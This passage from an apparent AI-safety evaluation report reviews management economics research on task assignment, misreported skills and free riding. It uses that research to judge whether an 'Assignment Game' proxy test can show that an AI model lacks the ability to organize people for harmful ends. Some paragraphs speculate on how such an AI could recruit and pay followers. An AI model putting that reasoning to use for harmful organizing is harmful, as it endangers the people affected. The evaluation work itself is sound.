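The first was how often the manager began with the best matching. The second was how often the manager made a monitoring error, which meant leaving someone to waste effort on a module that was at least 10 points ahead of the weakest one when time ran out. This happened in 13 percent of teams, and managers one SD above average in contribution had roughly half the error rate.

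The third measure was motivation. The researchers calculated how fast workers solved problems under each manager, after allowing for how well they had done alone on the same kind of problem. If workers were consistently faster under one manager, they attributed the difference to that manager's ability to motivate. They checked whether managers who were good at a module were helping their workers with the answers, and found no sign of it. The measure would still pick up anything else that speeds workers up, such as clear instructions or a manager who doesn't interrupt.

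The researchers then used these measures to explain differences in manager contribution.

| What the regression includes | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| First matching | 4.2% |
| Monitoring errors | 11.3% |
| Motivation | 15.4% |
| First matching and monitoring errors | 14.5% |
| All three | 29.2% |

Starting with the best matching mattered least, adding only about three percentage points once the regression includes monitoring. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) stressed the importance of task allocation and reported that a good manager had about twice the impact of a good worker. In the 2025 version, they report that the two have about the same impact, and they rank monitoring and motivation above allocation.

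There are two good defenses of the assignment test. First, monitoring is partly assignment, since its purpose is to move people to where they are needed, as Weidmann and colleagues note. If we count monitoring as assignment, then assignment explains about as much as motivation does. Second, the comparison is somewhat biased against the initial matching. Managers choose the matching before the team starts, whereas the motivation and monitoring measures come from the same eight minutes as the score. If a worker happens to have a good round, the manager's motivation figure and the team's score both rise, so luck inflates the apparent importance of motivation. It does the same for monitoring, because one module that goes badly both lowers the score and leaves the others far ahead, which counts as a monitoring error.

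Neither reply makes the game a test of monitoring. Managers in the experiment had to notice a problem, ask the workers about it and act on their answers within minutes, whereas the game displays the figures automatically. The scoring rule also affects how much monitoring matters. If teams had earned points for every correct answer, effort on a module that was ahead would not have been wasted, and the first matching would probably have explained more. The 4 percent therefore applies to work in which the weakest part holds back the rest, which would be true of some harmful plans but not others.

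### What 0.23 means for a decision

Suppose someone uses the Assignment Game to screen out poor managers and rejects everyone who scores below the median. If scores and contributions follow a bivariate normal distribution (each is bell-shaped and the relation between them is linear), the share of rejected people who are in fact above-median managers is

1/2 − arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation. With *r* = 0.23 this is 43 percent. Tossing a coin would give 50 percent. At the ends of the confidence interval the share would be 49 and 36 percent.

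This understates what the game can do, because measured contribution is a noisy guide to how good a manager really is. Four teams are too few to average out the luck, and noise of this kind lowers the correlation. The published figures allow a rough correction. Set the total variance of team scores at 1. The members' solo skills explain about 0.12 of it and lasting differences between managers explain 0.22², or about 0.05. The remaining 0.83 is noise, which averaging over four teams reduces to about 0.21. Only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.21), or 19 percent, of the variance in measured contribution then reflects real differences between managers. The correlation between the game and true contribution would be

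0.23 / √0.19 ≈ 0.53

The corrected correlation of 0.53 is strong for a short test, so the small uncorrected figure of 0.23 is not a good reason to dismiss the game. But the correction is only as reliable as the estimated manager effect, and it widens the confidence interval as it raises the correlation. Even at 0.53, about 32 percent of below-median scorers would be above-median managers.

An inability argument depends on how often a very capable organizer would fail the test. In the earlier example, reviewers start with a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and half of all models fail. For illustration, "dangerous" here means being among the best tenth of organizers. If the correlation is 0.23, about 34 percent of dangerous organizers would fail, and a failed test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 7. If the correlation is 0.53, about 14 percent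 would fail, and the chance falls to about 3 percent. The second result is useful evidence, but it is far from showing that no dangerous organizer could fail.

Hiring demands less of the test than a safety case does, since an employer gains from even a weak signal. Weidmann and colleagues simulated choosing managers from the top third of game scores and found them 0.7 SD better than self-promoted managers. Much of this gain probably comes from dropping self-promotion, because a correlation of 0.23 implies an improvement of only about 0.25 SD over choosing managers at random. An employer might be happy with either gain, since wrongly rejecting a candidate does the company little harm. In a safety case, the serious mistake is to miss a capable system because it fails the test, and a better average does not rule that out.

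### What the experiment held fixed

The laboratory teams were made up of real people, but the experiment left out much of what makes people hard to lead. Managers saw accurate skill scores for everyone on the team and could look at them again at any time. The scores came from tests on which workers earned a bonus for doing well, so they had a reason to try. Nobody could get an easier job by claiming to be bad at spatial puzzles.

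Each worker received £33 for the group session whatever the team did, and chose how hard to work. A manager received £25 plus a bonus of £4 to £12 that depended on the team's results. Managers couldn't offer money for harder work or dock anyone's pay, so they could only talk to people. Motivation still explained more of the variance than either of the other measures, which suggests that effort matters even in a short task among volunteers. The result doesn't show which managers would do well if they could hand out bonuses, or if their workers had grown tired of them after six months.

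The managers also didn't have to win their authority. The experimenters gave them the role, explained it to everyone and set up the task so that the manager decided who worked on which module. Under the rules, workers had no way to quit a team or choose another manager, and each team lasted only about 15 minutes. Even in the self-promotion sessions, managers only had to tell the researchers that they wanted the job, not persuade the people they would lead.

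Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge that their task leaves out skills that matter in long relationships, such as resolving conflicts. The store study partly fills this gap, since store managers deal with the same staff for months or years. But those managers also have the backing of a large company, with contracts and a chain of command. Both studies therefore concern people who manage within an institution that has already given them authority. An AI system trying to organize people for a harmful purpose might have no such institution, unless it took over an existing one or somebody inside let it use their authority.

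### From people to models

All of these correlations come from people, and the reason for them may not apply to AI. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. This tendency was weak in the laboratory sample, where scores on the three kinds of problem correlated at only 0.16 to 0.19. Even so, when the researchers put the game and the intelligence test in one regression, with controls, neither was statistically significant by itself, although the average of the two scores was. The game may therefore have predicted contribution in that sample largely because it overlaps with general ability. The results from the stores suggest otherwise, so the question is open even for people.

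Skill at assigning work and skill at dealing with people can be less closely linked in an AI model than in a person. A solver gives a model a perfect assignment score but doesn't make it better at encouraging a discouraged worker. If every model with a solver gets the top score, the score doesn't vary among them and so can't correlate with anything. A model without a solver may score badly on the assignment test and still be good at talking to people, since it learned to converse from a large amount of human writing.

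The correlation found in people is also less relevant when developers test a model for inability, because they first train the model on the proxy task. The people in these studies had not trained for the Assignment Game. Training a model on thousands of assignment tables is like coaching job applicants on the game for months, which would raise their scores but probably make those scores less predictive of how they lead.

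Some correlation across models is still likely, because newer models tend to be better at most things, including the scheduling problems of Fish and colleagues. A model that is better at scheduling may also be better at persuading people simply because it is newer. This correlation would be little help in comparing two models released in the same month, or in judging a model trained specially to lead.

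Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with models as managers, randomly assigning each to several teams of people. Weidmann and colleagues mention research on leading teams of AI agents, but the leaders were human. A model can lead hundreds of teams without getting tired, so researchers could measure its contribution much more precisely than a person's. They would still need about 146 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23 at the usual significance level. If precise measurement raised the correlation to 0.53, about 26 independent models would be enough. Models from the same developer often share data and training methods, so 26 of them would provide less independent evidence than 26 people.

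## When workers misreport their skills

In the laboratory experiment by Weidmann and colleagues, managers could look up accurate skill scores for everyone on their team. Most leaders have to ask workers what they are good at, and workers may not answer honestly if they know how their answers will be used.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy supply the figures in the table themselves. Ana prefers task 1, but the best matching puts her on task 2, where she produces 7 units a day, so she reports that she produces only 4 there. On the reported figures, the best matching is Ana on task 1, Ben on task 2 and Cy on task 3, for 18 units. A manager who chooses it scores 100 percent against the reports. The team produces those 18 units, but it could have produced 20, so the true assignment score is 90 percent.

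Any figure below 5 would have got Ana what she wanted. She could also have claimed 12 units at task 1, but the manager would have noticed when she produced only 9. Understating her skill at task 2 is safer, because she then isn't assigned the task that would expose the lie.

A manager who recognized the lie would score lower on a test that uses the reported figures. Suppose he remembers that Ana did well at task 2 last spring and puts her there anyway. The team produces 20 units, but this matching is worth only 17 units by the reported figures, so his score is 17/18, or 94 percent.

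### Reasons to claim more or less

People overstate their skills to get hired, paid or promoted. They understate them to avoid a task they dislike, or to stop a manager from expecting more of them.

Foster care shows why a good worker might keep quiet about her skills. Highsmith (2026), in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, cites a survey of 150 caseworkers and 65 supervisors. Some supervisors matched cases to competence, so experienced caseworkers got one difficult case after another and became "overwhelmed". A new colleague who saw this might choose not to mention that she speaks Spanish. But a manager would want to hear about some kinds of reluctance. Years after one caseworker lost a baby on her caseload, her manager still asks before giving her a case with a baby.

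### What people tell an employer

Exley and Kessler (2019), in *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, measured how people describe their own performance when money depends on the description. Participants recruited online answered 20 questions from a test the American military uses to decide who qualifies for which job. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that they had performed well.

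In one version of the experiment, participants knew that an employer might see this rating, and nothing else about them, before deciding whether to hire them and at what wage. Another 300 people played the employers. Wages ran from 25 to 100 cents, and each extra point on the scale raised a participant's pay by about 0.2 cents on average. In another version, there was no employer and the rating did not affect pay.

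Participants rated themselves twice. Before the second rating, the researchers told them their exact score and how it compared with other people's. The average second ratings, with about 300 people in each version, were as follows.

| | An employer may see the rating | No employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 59.4 | 50.8 |
| Women | 48.5 | 39.9 |

Both men and women rated themselves almost 9 points higher when an employer might be reading. They knew their scores, so overconfidence can't explain the difference. But "I performed well" has no exact meaning, so nobody had to state a falsehood to gain from a higher rating. A claim to produce 12 units a day is more exact, so people might inflate it less.

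Women rated themselves about 11 points lower than men in both versions, although they did slightly better on the test across the whole study. Before learning their scores, men guessed on average that they had answered 10.7 questions correctly, but they had actually answered 9.3. Women guessed 8.5 and had answered 10.0. A table of self-reported skills would therefore contain unintentional errors, which a manager could not remove by discounting everyone's claims equally. In the published version, which has the same title, Exley and Kessler (2022) found no gender gap on a task that people associate more with women, so a manager correcting for gender would need different corrections for different tasks.

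The researchers also ran a version in which the employer might learn the true score. Ratings hardly changed, at 58.3 for men and 50.5 for women. The instructions didn't say how likely the employer was to learn the score, and a definite check might have had more effect.

Such errors can affect who does which job. Megalokonomou, Silva-Goncalves and van Veldhuizen (2025) had advisers read workers' self-assessments and recommend either a more or a less ambitious task. Women rated themselves lower than men did and got less ambitious advice. The difference in advice shrank when the researchers told advisers how the workers had actually performed, or that women tend to describe themselves more modestly.

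### Hiding ability to keep targets low

Workers can also misreport their skills by working more slowly than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect when workers do it because they expect good results to bring higher targets or lower pay per item.

Holding back is hard to detect in a real workplace, because nobody knows what the workers could have produced. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, so first measured how fast people work when they have no reason to hold back. Participants at Texas Tech University stuffed envelopes for the alumni association in two ten-minute periods. In the baseline condition, 42 people earned 20 cents per envelope throughout. They averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second. Individual totals in the first period ranged from 17 to 54.

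Another 45 people would earn only 10 cents per envelope in the second period if they finished more than 29 in the first. About three quarters of the baseline group had exceeded 29. An average worker who ignored the threshold would earn about $11.40 in total, while one who stopped at 29 and then worked normally would earn about $14.70. Even someone as fast as the quickest people in the baseline group would earn $18.40 by stopping, instead of $17.10.

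Cardella and Depew found strong evidence that people held back under this rule. They also found that holding back made people less productive in the second period, probably because they had practised less.

In a third condition, participants worked in groups of seven, and everyone's rate fell if four or more of them passed 29. Participants held back very little, since each could work at full speed and leave the restraint to the others. But the effect returned when groups could talk privately for three minutes before starting. Colleagues who can talk to one another may therefore be able to hide their abilities together, and most leaders can't stop their workers from talking.

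Earlier evidence is mixed. Cardella and Depew review a 1998 experiment in which most participants revealed their ability straight away, and later ones in which many capable participants hid it. In one of these, from 2011, participants almost stopped hiding their ability when workers and firms had to compete. In a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, workers slowed down during a trial period when a slow trial could earn them a higher rate per tree. People must also understand an incentive before they can respond to it. In field and laboratory experiments, the economist David Huffman and his co-authors found that complicated pay schemes led workers to put in more effort than a fully rational worker would.

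### Paying for honest reports

A manager with money can use it to give workers a reason to report their skills honestly. The best-known method, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, ties each worker's reward to the team's total output.

Suppose Ana would give up one unit of pay to do task 1 instead of task 2. The employer promises her one unit of pay for every unit the whole team produces. If she lies about her skills to get task 1, the team produces 18 units, so she gets 18 in pay plus the equivalent of 1 from doing the task she prefers, for a total of 19. If she reports honestly, the team produces 20 units and she gets 20, so she is better off telling the truth.

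Pay has to depend on what the team produces. If it depended on the reported figures, Ana could claim 100 units at task 2 and be paid for them.

If the employer makes this promise to all three workers, she owes 60 units for 20 units of output. She can reduce the bill by deducting from each worker's pay an amount that doesn't depend on that worker's own report. The usual deduction is the most the other workers could have produced without that worker, according to their reports.

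| | Team output | Best output of the other two | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Ben | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Cy | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The employer now pays 16 units and keeps 4, the same split that the fees in the Hungarian algorithm produced. Ana still has no reason to lie, because lying would give her 18 − 14 + 1 = 5 units instead of 6.

Getting workers to report their skills honestly can cost the employer more than she gains from it. If all three would have worked for a flat wage of 3 units, she could have paid 9 units, accepted Ana's lie and kept 9 of the 18 units produced. She could deduct more under the honest scheme, but she has to set the deductions before she knows how skilled her workers are. If she deducts too much, somebody will earn less than 3 units and leave.

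The scheme also doesn't always lead to the highest output. If Ana valued task 1 at three extra units, lying would be worth 21 units to her and honesty 20. Under the full mechanism, workers report their preferences as well as their skills, and their enjoyment counts toward the total. Ana could then get task 1 by honestly reporting how much she likes it. The team would produce 18 units, and a test based only on output would count this as a mistake.

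The pay rule has two further weaknesses. First, Ana can be sure that honesty is her best choice only if the others are honest. If Ben hid his skill at task 1, she could raise the team's output, and her own pay, by exaggerating her skill at task 2 to undo the damage. Second, workers can collude. If Cy reports 5 units at task 2 instead of 6, the matching and Cy's pay stay the same, but Ana's pay rises to 7 and Ben's to 6. The employer's share falls from 4 units to 2, and the three workers can divide the gain.

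### When the worker may also not try

These payments are designed on the assumption that workers do their best once they have a task. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, study an employer who does not know how able the workers are or whether they will try.

Start with a single task. If a worker tries, she succeeds with probability *p*, and trying costs her *c*. Only she knows these two numbers. The employer asks all the workers to report theirs, chooses one of them and promises a payment α if the task succeeds. The chosen worker then decides whether to try. Trying is worth

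α*p* − *c* = *p* × (α − *c*/*p*)

so she tries only if the payment is at least *c*/*p*, which Bollini and colleagues call her critical value. The *p* in front makes every offer more or less valuable to her but doesn't change which offer she likes best. Her incentive to lie therefore depends on the single number *c*/*p*, although she has two secrets.

Suppose a worker might be reliable but expensive (*p* = 0.8, *c* = 0.2) or less reliable but cheap (*p* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1). The critical values are 0.25 and 0.20. If success is worth 1 to the employer and she pays only the critical value for it, she earns 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 on average from the reliable type and 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 from the cheap one. She would therefore like to hire the worker more often if the worker is reliable. But Bollini and colleagues prove that a mechanism that induces honest reports can never give a worker the task more often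 for having a higher critical value, because the cheap type would then pretend to be the reliable one.

For one task, they find the most profitable mechanism that keeps workers honest and gets the chosen worker to make an effort, and they show that a computer can find it quickly. The mechanism gives each worker a score that balances expected profit against the cost of keeping that worker honest. The task goes to the worker with the highest positive score, or to nobody if no score is positive. The employer can, without losing any profit, set the payments so that honesty is every worker's best choice whatever the others report.

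The employer has only a weak guarantee on profit. With *N* workers, each of whom could be one of *K* types, she earns at least 1/(*NK*) of what she could earn if she knew everyone's type. For three workers with four possible types each, this is one twelfth. An ordinary employer might lose much less than in this worst case, but no mechanism can improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor.

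With several tasks, there may be no best mechanism. Bollini and colleagues give an example with two workers, two tasks and two types of each worker. The employer can always earn slightly more by making certain assignments rarer and promising a larger payment for success in them, so her profit approaches a limit but never reaches it. For a fixed number of workers, a computer can find a mechanism that gives workers no reason to misreport their skills and gets as close to the limit as the employer likes. A tester could therefore score a manager against the limit, but doing so is much harder than comparing an answer with the output of the Hungarian algorithm.

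### Rules without payments

The food bank coordinator has no money to offer, so a volunteer's report affects the volunteer only by changing which task he gets. If one statement about his driving would put him in the van and another in the packing room, he will make whichever one gets him the task he prefers, whether or not it is true. So a strategyproof rule without payments has to ignore what a worker says about his own skill, unless he doesn't care which task he gets.

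The assignment rule could still use what colleagues say about a worker, although they may have their own reasons to lie. For example, Ana's lie about her skills moves Ben from task 1 to task 2, so he would contradict her if he likes task 1 and back her up if he doesn't.

Alternatively, the manager could stop asking about skill and ask people what they would like to do, hoping that they like what they are good at. Even this has limits. In 1990 Zhou proved a conjecture by Gale, as *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation* (2020) recounts. It concerns three things one might want from a rule that assigns tasks by preference, possibly with the help of a lottery:

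- No worker can gain by misreporting (the rule is strategyproof).
- Workers who report the same preferences get the same chances (equal treatment of equals).
- No other lottery over the tasks would suit one worker better without suiting another worse (ex-ante efficiency).

Zhou showed that no rule has all three. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) explains that the theorem covers rules that ask workers how much they value each task. *A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* (2014) proves a related result for rules that use only workers' rankings. The conflict remains with four or more workers, even if their preferences can differ only in very limited ways.

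A manager can have the first two properties by drawing names from a hat and letting each person in turn choose from the remaining tasks. This rule is also efficient in a weaker sense, because no later swap would please one person without displeasing another. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that it is the only rule with all three properties when there are three workers and three tasks.

The honest rule can greatly reduce output. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy each prefer the tasks at which they produce most. If Ben chooses first and Ana second, the team produces 20 units, but the average over all six orders is 17.7. That is slightly less than the 18 units the team produced when Ana lied, though the comparison would be less favourable to lying if Ben and Cy misreported too.

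When some tasks may go undone, the rule can also be wasteful, meaning that a worker may get a task she likes less even though one she prefers may be left over. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) proves that no strategyproof rule can avoid even a mild form of this waste while treating workers with almost the same preferences alike.

Highsmith proves an impossibility result that is closer to ordinary management, where tasks keep arriving. American foster care agencies often give each new case to the caseworker who has waited longest. This rule is balanced, meaning that everyone gets the same amount of work in the long run, but it ignores caseworkers' preferences. Highsmith shows that no rule can be efficient, balanced and strategyproof at once, where efficient means that no reallocation would suit one worker better without suiting another worse.

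A rule can have any two of these properties. Giving all the work to one person is efficient and strategyproof, and a form of rotation is balanced and strategyproof. A rule that is efficient and balanced has to give each kind of case to the workers who like it most compared with other cases. It can't compensate anyone with a lighter load, because the loads have to stay balanced. A caseworker who slightly prefers teenagers to toddlers can therefore be assigned more teenagers by claiming a strong preference.

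Highsmith proposes an efficient and balanced rule that gives workers play money to spend on chances of getting future cases. Workers can manipulate the rule, but he proves that their gains usually become negligible as an agency gets larger, provided that the variety of cases also grows and every case counts as the same amount of work. If some cases count for more than others, workers in his simulations can still gain a lot by lying.

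Highsmith's rule, like Zhou's theorem, aims to please workers, not to maximize output. Workers may prefer the cases they handle best or just the easy ones, so Highsmith suggests that an agency combine its existing records with a one-question survey to predict whether his rule would help or harm the children. In his simulations, the prediction was correct about 90 percent of the time with about twenty workers.

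### Testing workers and learning from results

One objection is that a competent leader doesn't have to rely on workers' own reports of their skills. She can test them, watch how the work goes and correct the table.

Amayuelas and colleagues tried this with AI workers in their simulated kitchen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the plans, and one to three weaker models carried them out, in seven combinations. In one condition, the planner started with no information about its workers and had to infer their abilities during the game. In the other, the researchers gave it the success rate of each model's past actions. The planner completed more orders per dollar with this information, especially when some workers were weak. Without it, the planner had trouble identifying which workers were good at which tasks.

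The workers in this experiment had no reason to hide anything, so inferring their abilities should have been easier than it would be with people like Ana. But the experiment used only one planner, now an old model, and newer ones may learn faster. The hint was also just one number per worker, which shows who is better overall and so helps a planner avoid relying on a weak worker, but doesn't show comparative advantage.

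In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the information. They gave eleven AI models long tasks and let each model hand parts of the work to the others. They then counted how often the work went to the model with the best measured record at the required skill.

| What the model could learn about the others | Work that went to the best one |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
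| Profiles from developers' claims and public leaderboards | 7.5% |
| Profiles written by two other AI models after reading past work | 15.5% |
| Measured success rates, supplied at the start | 20.8% |
| Measured success rates, available on request | 29.5% |

Developers' claims about their own models are the closest thing here to workers describing their own skills. Profiles based partly on these claims led to worse choices than the models' names alone, and much worse choices than measured results supplied in the same way. The profiles also included leaderboard results and one person's notes, so self-promotion may not be why they were unhelpful.

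The models completed about the same share of tasks in every condition, even when they chose workers better, possibly because they seldom delegated. When given only names, they delegated between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task, depending on the kind of task. Gao and colleagues estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that perfect delegation would raise success rates by 15 to 31 percentage points.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how to keep workers honest while learning about them. In its model, an employer pays people to label images but can't check the labels, and the workers may lie or answer without looking. She starts out knowing nothing about them, so she needs payments that encourage honesty under a wide range of assumptions, and these are expensive. As reports accumulate, she learns how the workers' answers relate to one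 another and can lower the payments while keeping the workers honest with high probability. The total extra cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average extra cost per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

Han and colleagues assume that workers care only about their pay in the current round, but Cardella and Depew's envelope stuffers earned more by thinking one period ahead. If workers know that the employer is learning and will pay them less once she has learned, they have a reason to mislead her, which the model leaves out.

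The same difficulty arises with Ana. Suppose the job lasts ten days and the manager tries her at task 2 on the first day. If she told the truth about producing 4 units, the team produces 17 units that day instead of 18, so the trial loses one unit. If she lied but works normally, the manager discovers her skill and gains 2 units a day, or 20 in all. The trial is then worthwhile if the chance that she lied is more than about 5 percent. But if Ana knows what the trial is for, she can produce only 4 units that day and return to task 1 the next. The manager then loses a unit and gets false evidence that she told the truth.

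Testing and watching therefore work well against exaggeration and honest mistakes, which become obvious once a worker does the task, but less well against workers who hide what they can do. A longer trial helps because Ana would have to spend more days at the task she is trying to avoid. Records from before she had a reason to hide anything also help.

An AI system that organized people for a harmful purpose would also have to deal with workers who misreport their skills, but this might not be a serious obstacle. Ana's lie reduces the team's output by only a tenth, and followers who share the leader's aim have less reason to lie than employees who want an easier job. A developer therefore can't count on workers' lies to stop a harmful plan. But a model's perfect score on an accurate table doesn't show that it could get accurate figures from the workers.

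## When workers hold back effort

Suppose Ana doesn't lie, so the table is accurate, and the manager gives her task 2, where she can produce 7 units a day. She would still rather do task 1, so she takes long breaks and works at 60 percent of her normal pace. She produces 4.2 units, Ben produces 8 and Cy produces 5, for a team total of 17.2.

The second-best matching in the table swaps Ana's and Ben's tasks. Ana then has the task she likes, and the team produces 18 units if everyone makes a full effort.

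| Tasks of Ana, Ben, Cy | Output in the table | Assignment score | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 100% | 17.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 18 | 90% | 18 |

The manager with the perfect score gets less done than the one who scores 90 percent whenever Ana's effort at task 2 is below 5/7 (about 71 percent).

Telling Ana to work harder may not help, because the manager can't see her effort. The manager sees only her output of 4.2 units, which could also result from late deliveries or a bad day. Economists call this problem moral hazard. It differs from outright refusal because Ana accepts the task and then does less than she could.

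The test can account for Ana's lower effort if she always does task 2 at 60 percent. Her figure for that task should then be 4.2, and the best matching in the corrected table is the one that produces 18 units. But if she is slacking only because Ben got the task she wanted, her output at task 2 depends on what Ben is doing, so the total is no longer the sum of separate cells that the Hungarian algorithm needs.

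The manager may also be able to get Ana to work harder, an option that an assignment test doesn't include. If she made a full effort at task 2, the team would produce 20 units, 2 more than with the other matching. If a bonus worth less than 2 units a day got her to do this, it would be better than moving her.

### Sharing what the team produces

A manager can count Ana's units, but when people produce something together, it may be impossible to tell who did how much. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) studied how such a team could pay its members.

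Take three equally skilled workers whose total output is the sum of their efforts, *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃. Effort *e* costs a worker *e*²/2, so each further bit of effort is more tiring than the one before. They share the output equally, which leaves the first worker with

(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃)/3 − *e*₁²/2

A little more effort brings her only a third of what it adds to output, since her two teammates get the rest. She therefore stops at an effort of 1/3, where the burden of doing slightly more equals her share of the gain. For the team as a whole, more effort is worthwhile up to 1.

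| | Effort of each worker | Team output | Output minus effort costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best for themselves | 1/3 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Each does what is best for the team | 1 | 3 | 1.50 |

All three workers would be better off if they all worked harder. But if only one raised her effort to 1, her own gain would fall from 0.28 to 0.06 units. This is free riding, and it can happen even when no one is unusually lazy.

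Because the workers are identical, every matching is optimal, so the manager's assignment score is 100 percent even though the team produces a third of what it should. Hiring more people doesn't help, because *n* workers would each choose an effort of 1/*n* and still produce one unit between them. Unequal shares don't help either, because each worker's effort equals her share and the shares add up to 1.

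Holmström proved that the problem is general. If a team always divides its whole output among its members, and can observe only the total, no way of dividing it will lead all of them to make the best effort. Border (2004) sets out the proof in notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose everyone is making the best effort and one of three workers slackens slightly, so that output falls by 0.01. She saves almost exactly 0.01 in effort costs, so her pay must fall by about that much to deter her. Nobody knows who slackened, so the other two must each lose about 0.01 as well. Total pay would have to fall by about 0.03, but it falls by only 0.01 because the team always shares out its whole output.

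The team therefore needs somebody to take the difference. In a scheme like the one Border describes, an owner might pay each worker 0.9 units if output reaches 3 and nothing if it doesn't. If the others are working fully, full effort costs a worker 0.5 and earns her 0.9, while slacking earns her nothing. But if she expects the other two to stay idle, reaching 3 alone would cost her 4.5 for the same 0.9, so she stays idle too. The scheme therefore depends on each worker expecting the others to work. It is also harsh when output depends partly on luck, because one bad day costs everyone their pay.

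The pay rule that kept Ana honest about her skills avoids the first of these weaknesses. If it pays each worker the team's output minus 2 units, full effort is each worker's best choice whatever the others do. But the owner would then gain by sabotaging her own team. When output is 3, the three workers receive all of it and she keeps nothing. If output falls to 2.9, they receive 2.7 in total and she keeps 0.2.

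Holmström concluded that firms whose owners and workers are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships, which divide all their proceeds among their members. People recruited by an AI system with a promise to split the proceeds would have the same reason to hold back effort as partners do, unless the system or an accomplice could credibly threaten to withhold the money.

The model is too pessimistic because its workers care only about pay and effort. The workers in Weidmann and colleagues' laboratory teams earned a flat fee, so the model predicts that they would do nothing, yet they worked. Teams can also get around the theorem by settling for slightly less than the best effort. If they do this in a way that makes slackers easier to identify, they can often get close to the best effort while still sharing all their output, according to later work cited in the Royal Swedish Academy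 of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the scientific background to that year's economics prize.

### When effort depends on the match

Holmström's workers would make the same effort whatever task they had. When effort depends on the task, as Ana's does, the usual advice to put the best people on the most valuable work may be wrong.

Suppose a firm pays each worker a share of what they produce. At full effort, Eli would produce 10 units at a good task and 5 at a poor one, while Dana would produce 11 and 5.5. On these figures, Dana should get the good task, because that yields 11 + 5 = 16 units instead of 5.5 + 10 = 15.5. But while Dana makes a full effort at either task, Eli makes only 40 percent of a full effort at the poor one because it pays him so little. Matching by skill then produces 11 + 2 = 13 units, and the reverse assignment still produces 15.5. Even a coin toss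 would do better than matching by skill, with an average of 14.25 units.

Van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2016), in *Adverse Selection, Moral Hazard and Endogenous Matching in a Dynamic Assignment Model*, give an example with many workers and tasks. The most skilled workers are already near the limit of what anyone can do, so a better task barely changes their effort, but it makes less skilled workers try much harder. In this example, giving better tasks to more skilled workers produces less than any other matching, including random assignment.

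The example works only if the cost of each further bit of effort grows at an accelerating percentage rate, which is unusual. Van der Schaar and colleagues prove that if the rate never accelerates, matching by skill beats random matching. Random matching can therefore do better, but a manager shouldn't assume so by default.

The main result from van der Schaar and colleagues may matter more in practice. They consider a firm that can't observe skill or effort, and each period gives the best tasks to whoever produced most in the period before. Workers who earn a share of their output work harder to get the better tasks. For one simple case, the researchers calculate the firm's profit exactly. The figures below are for very patient workers and, in the first three rows, for a firm that pays out half of all output.

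| How the firm assigns tasks | Profit, with random matching = 1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 |
| By skill, which the firm can observe | 1.8 |
| By output in the previous period | 2.4 |
| By skill, with pay tailored to each worker and task | 3.6 |

In the last three rows, the same workers end up doing the same tasks, so the assignment score is identical. The third firm knows less about its workers than the second but makes a third more profit, because its workers have to earn their tasks. This works because the better tasks are also the ones people want. The foster care supervisors did the opposite when they gave their best caseworkers the difficult cases.

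### What gets people to work harder

The best-known study of pay and effort is Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000). Lazear studied Safelite, an American company that fits car windscreens, as it switched from hourly wages to piece rates, a set payment for each job. Output per worker rose by 44 percent, and profits rose too. In an earlier version, Lazear put the gain in output at 20 to 36 percent, depending on what he held constant, and estimated that workers received about half of their individual productivity gains as higher wages.

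Only about half of the 44 percent gain came from the average worker producing more, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The other half came from selection, as more productive people chose to work for the company. A leader who has to work with existing staff should therefore expect a gain closer to 22 percent. Safelite changed its pay after a change of management, so the new managers may also have improved other things. But the economist Bruce Shearer found a gain of more than 20 percent from piece rates in a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, where this objection is weaker.

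Fitting windscreens and planting trees are easy to count and mostly the work of one person. Where luck has more influence on results, strong incentives become expensive, because most people dislike pay that varies for reasons outside their control. In a standard model that the Academy's paper describes, the worker gets a fixed wage plus a share *k* of her output. If effort costs *e*²/2 and output is effort plus luck, her effort equals *k*, and the best share is

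*k* = 1/(1 + *rV*)

where *V* is the variance of the luck and *r* measures how much she dislikes risk. With no luck, the best share is 1 and she makes a full effort. If *rV* is 1, the best share is one half, and so is her effort. Even an excellent manager would then get half the effort that the table assumes.

A manager can do better by finding other evidence of effort. If late deliveries slow everyone down, for example, comparing Ana's results with Ben's removes some of the effect of luck. But people who compete for rewards have less reason to help each other.

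Incentive pay also draws effort away from work the manager doesn't measure. The Academy's paper cites a field experiment in Chinese factories in which a piece-rate bonus raised output but lowered quality. In another experiment, teachers whose pay depended on test scores spent more time preparing pupils for the test, with little sign that they taught the subject better. When an important part of a job is hard to measure, the best contract may be a fixed salary with no incentive pay.

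In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls that the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom hired him at 23 to run a linear programme, a much larger relative of the assignment problem, meant to advise managers on where to invest. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers would get them the money, and he recommended abandoning the project. He then proposed charging the factories for funds through a market-like system, which also failed. After 25 years of research on incentives, he concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all.

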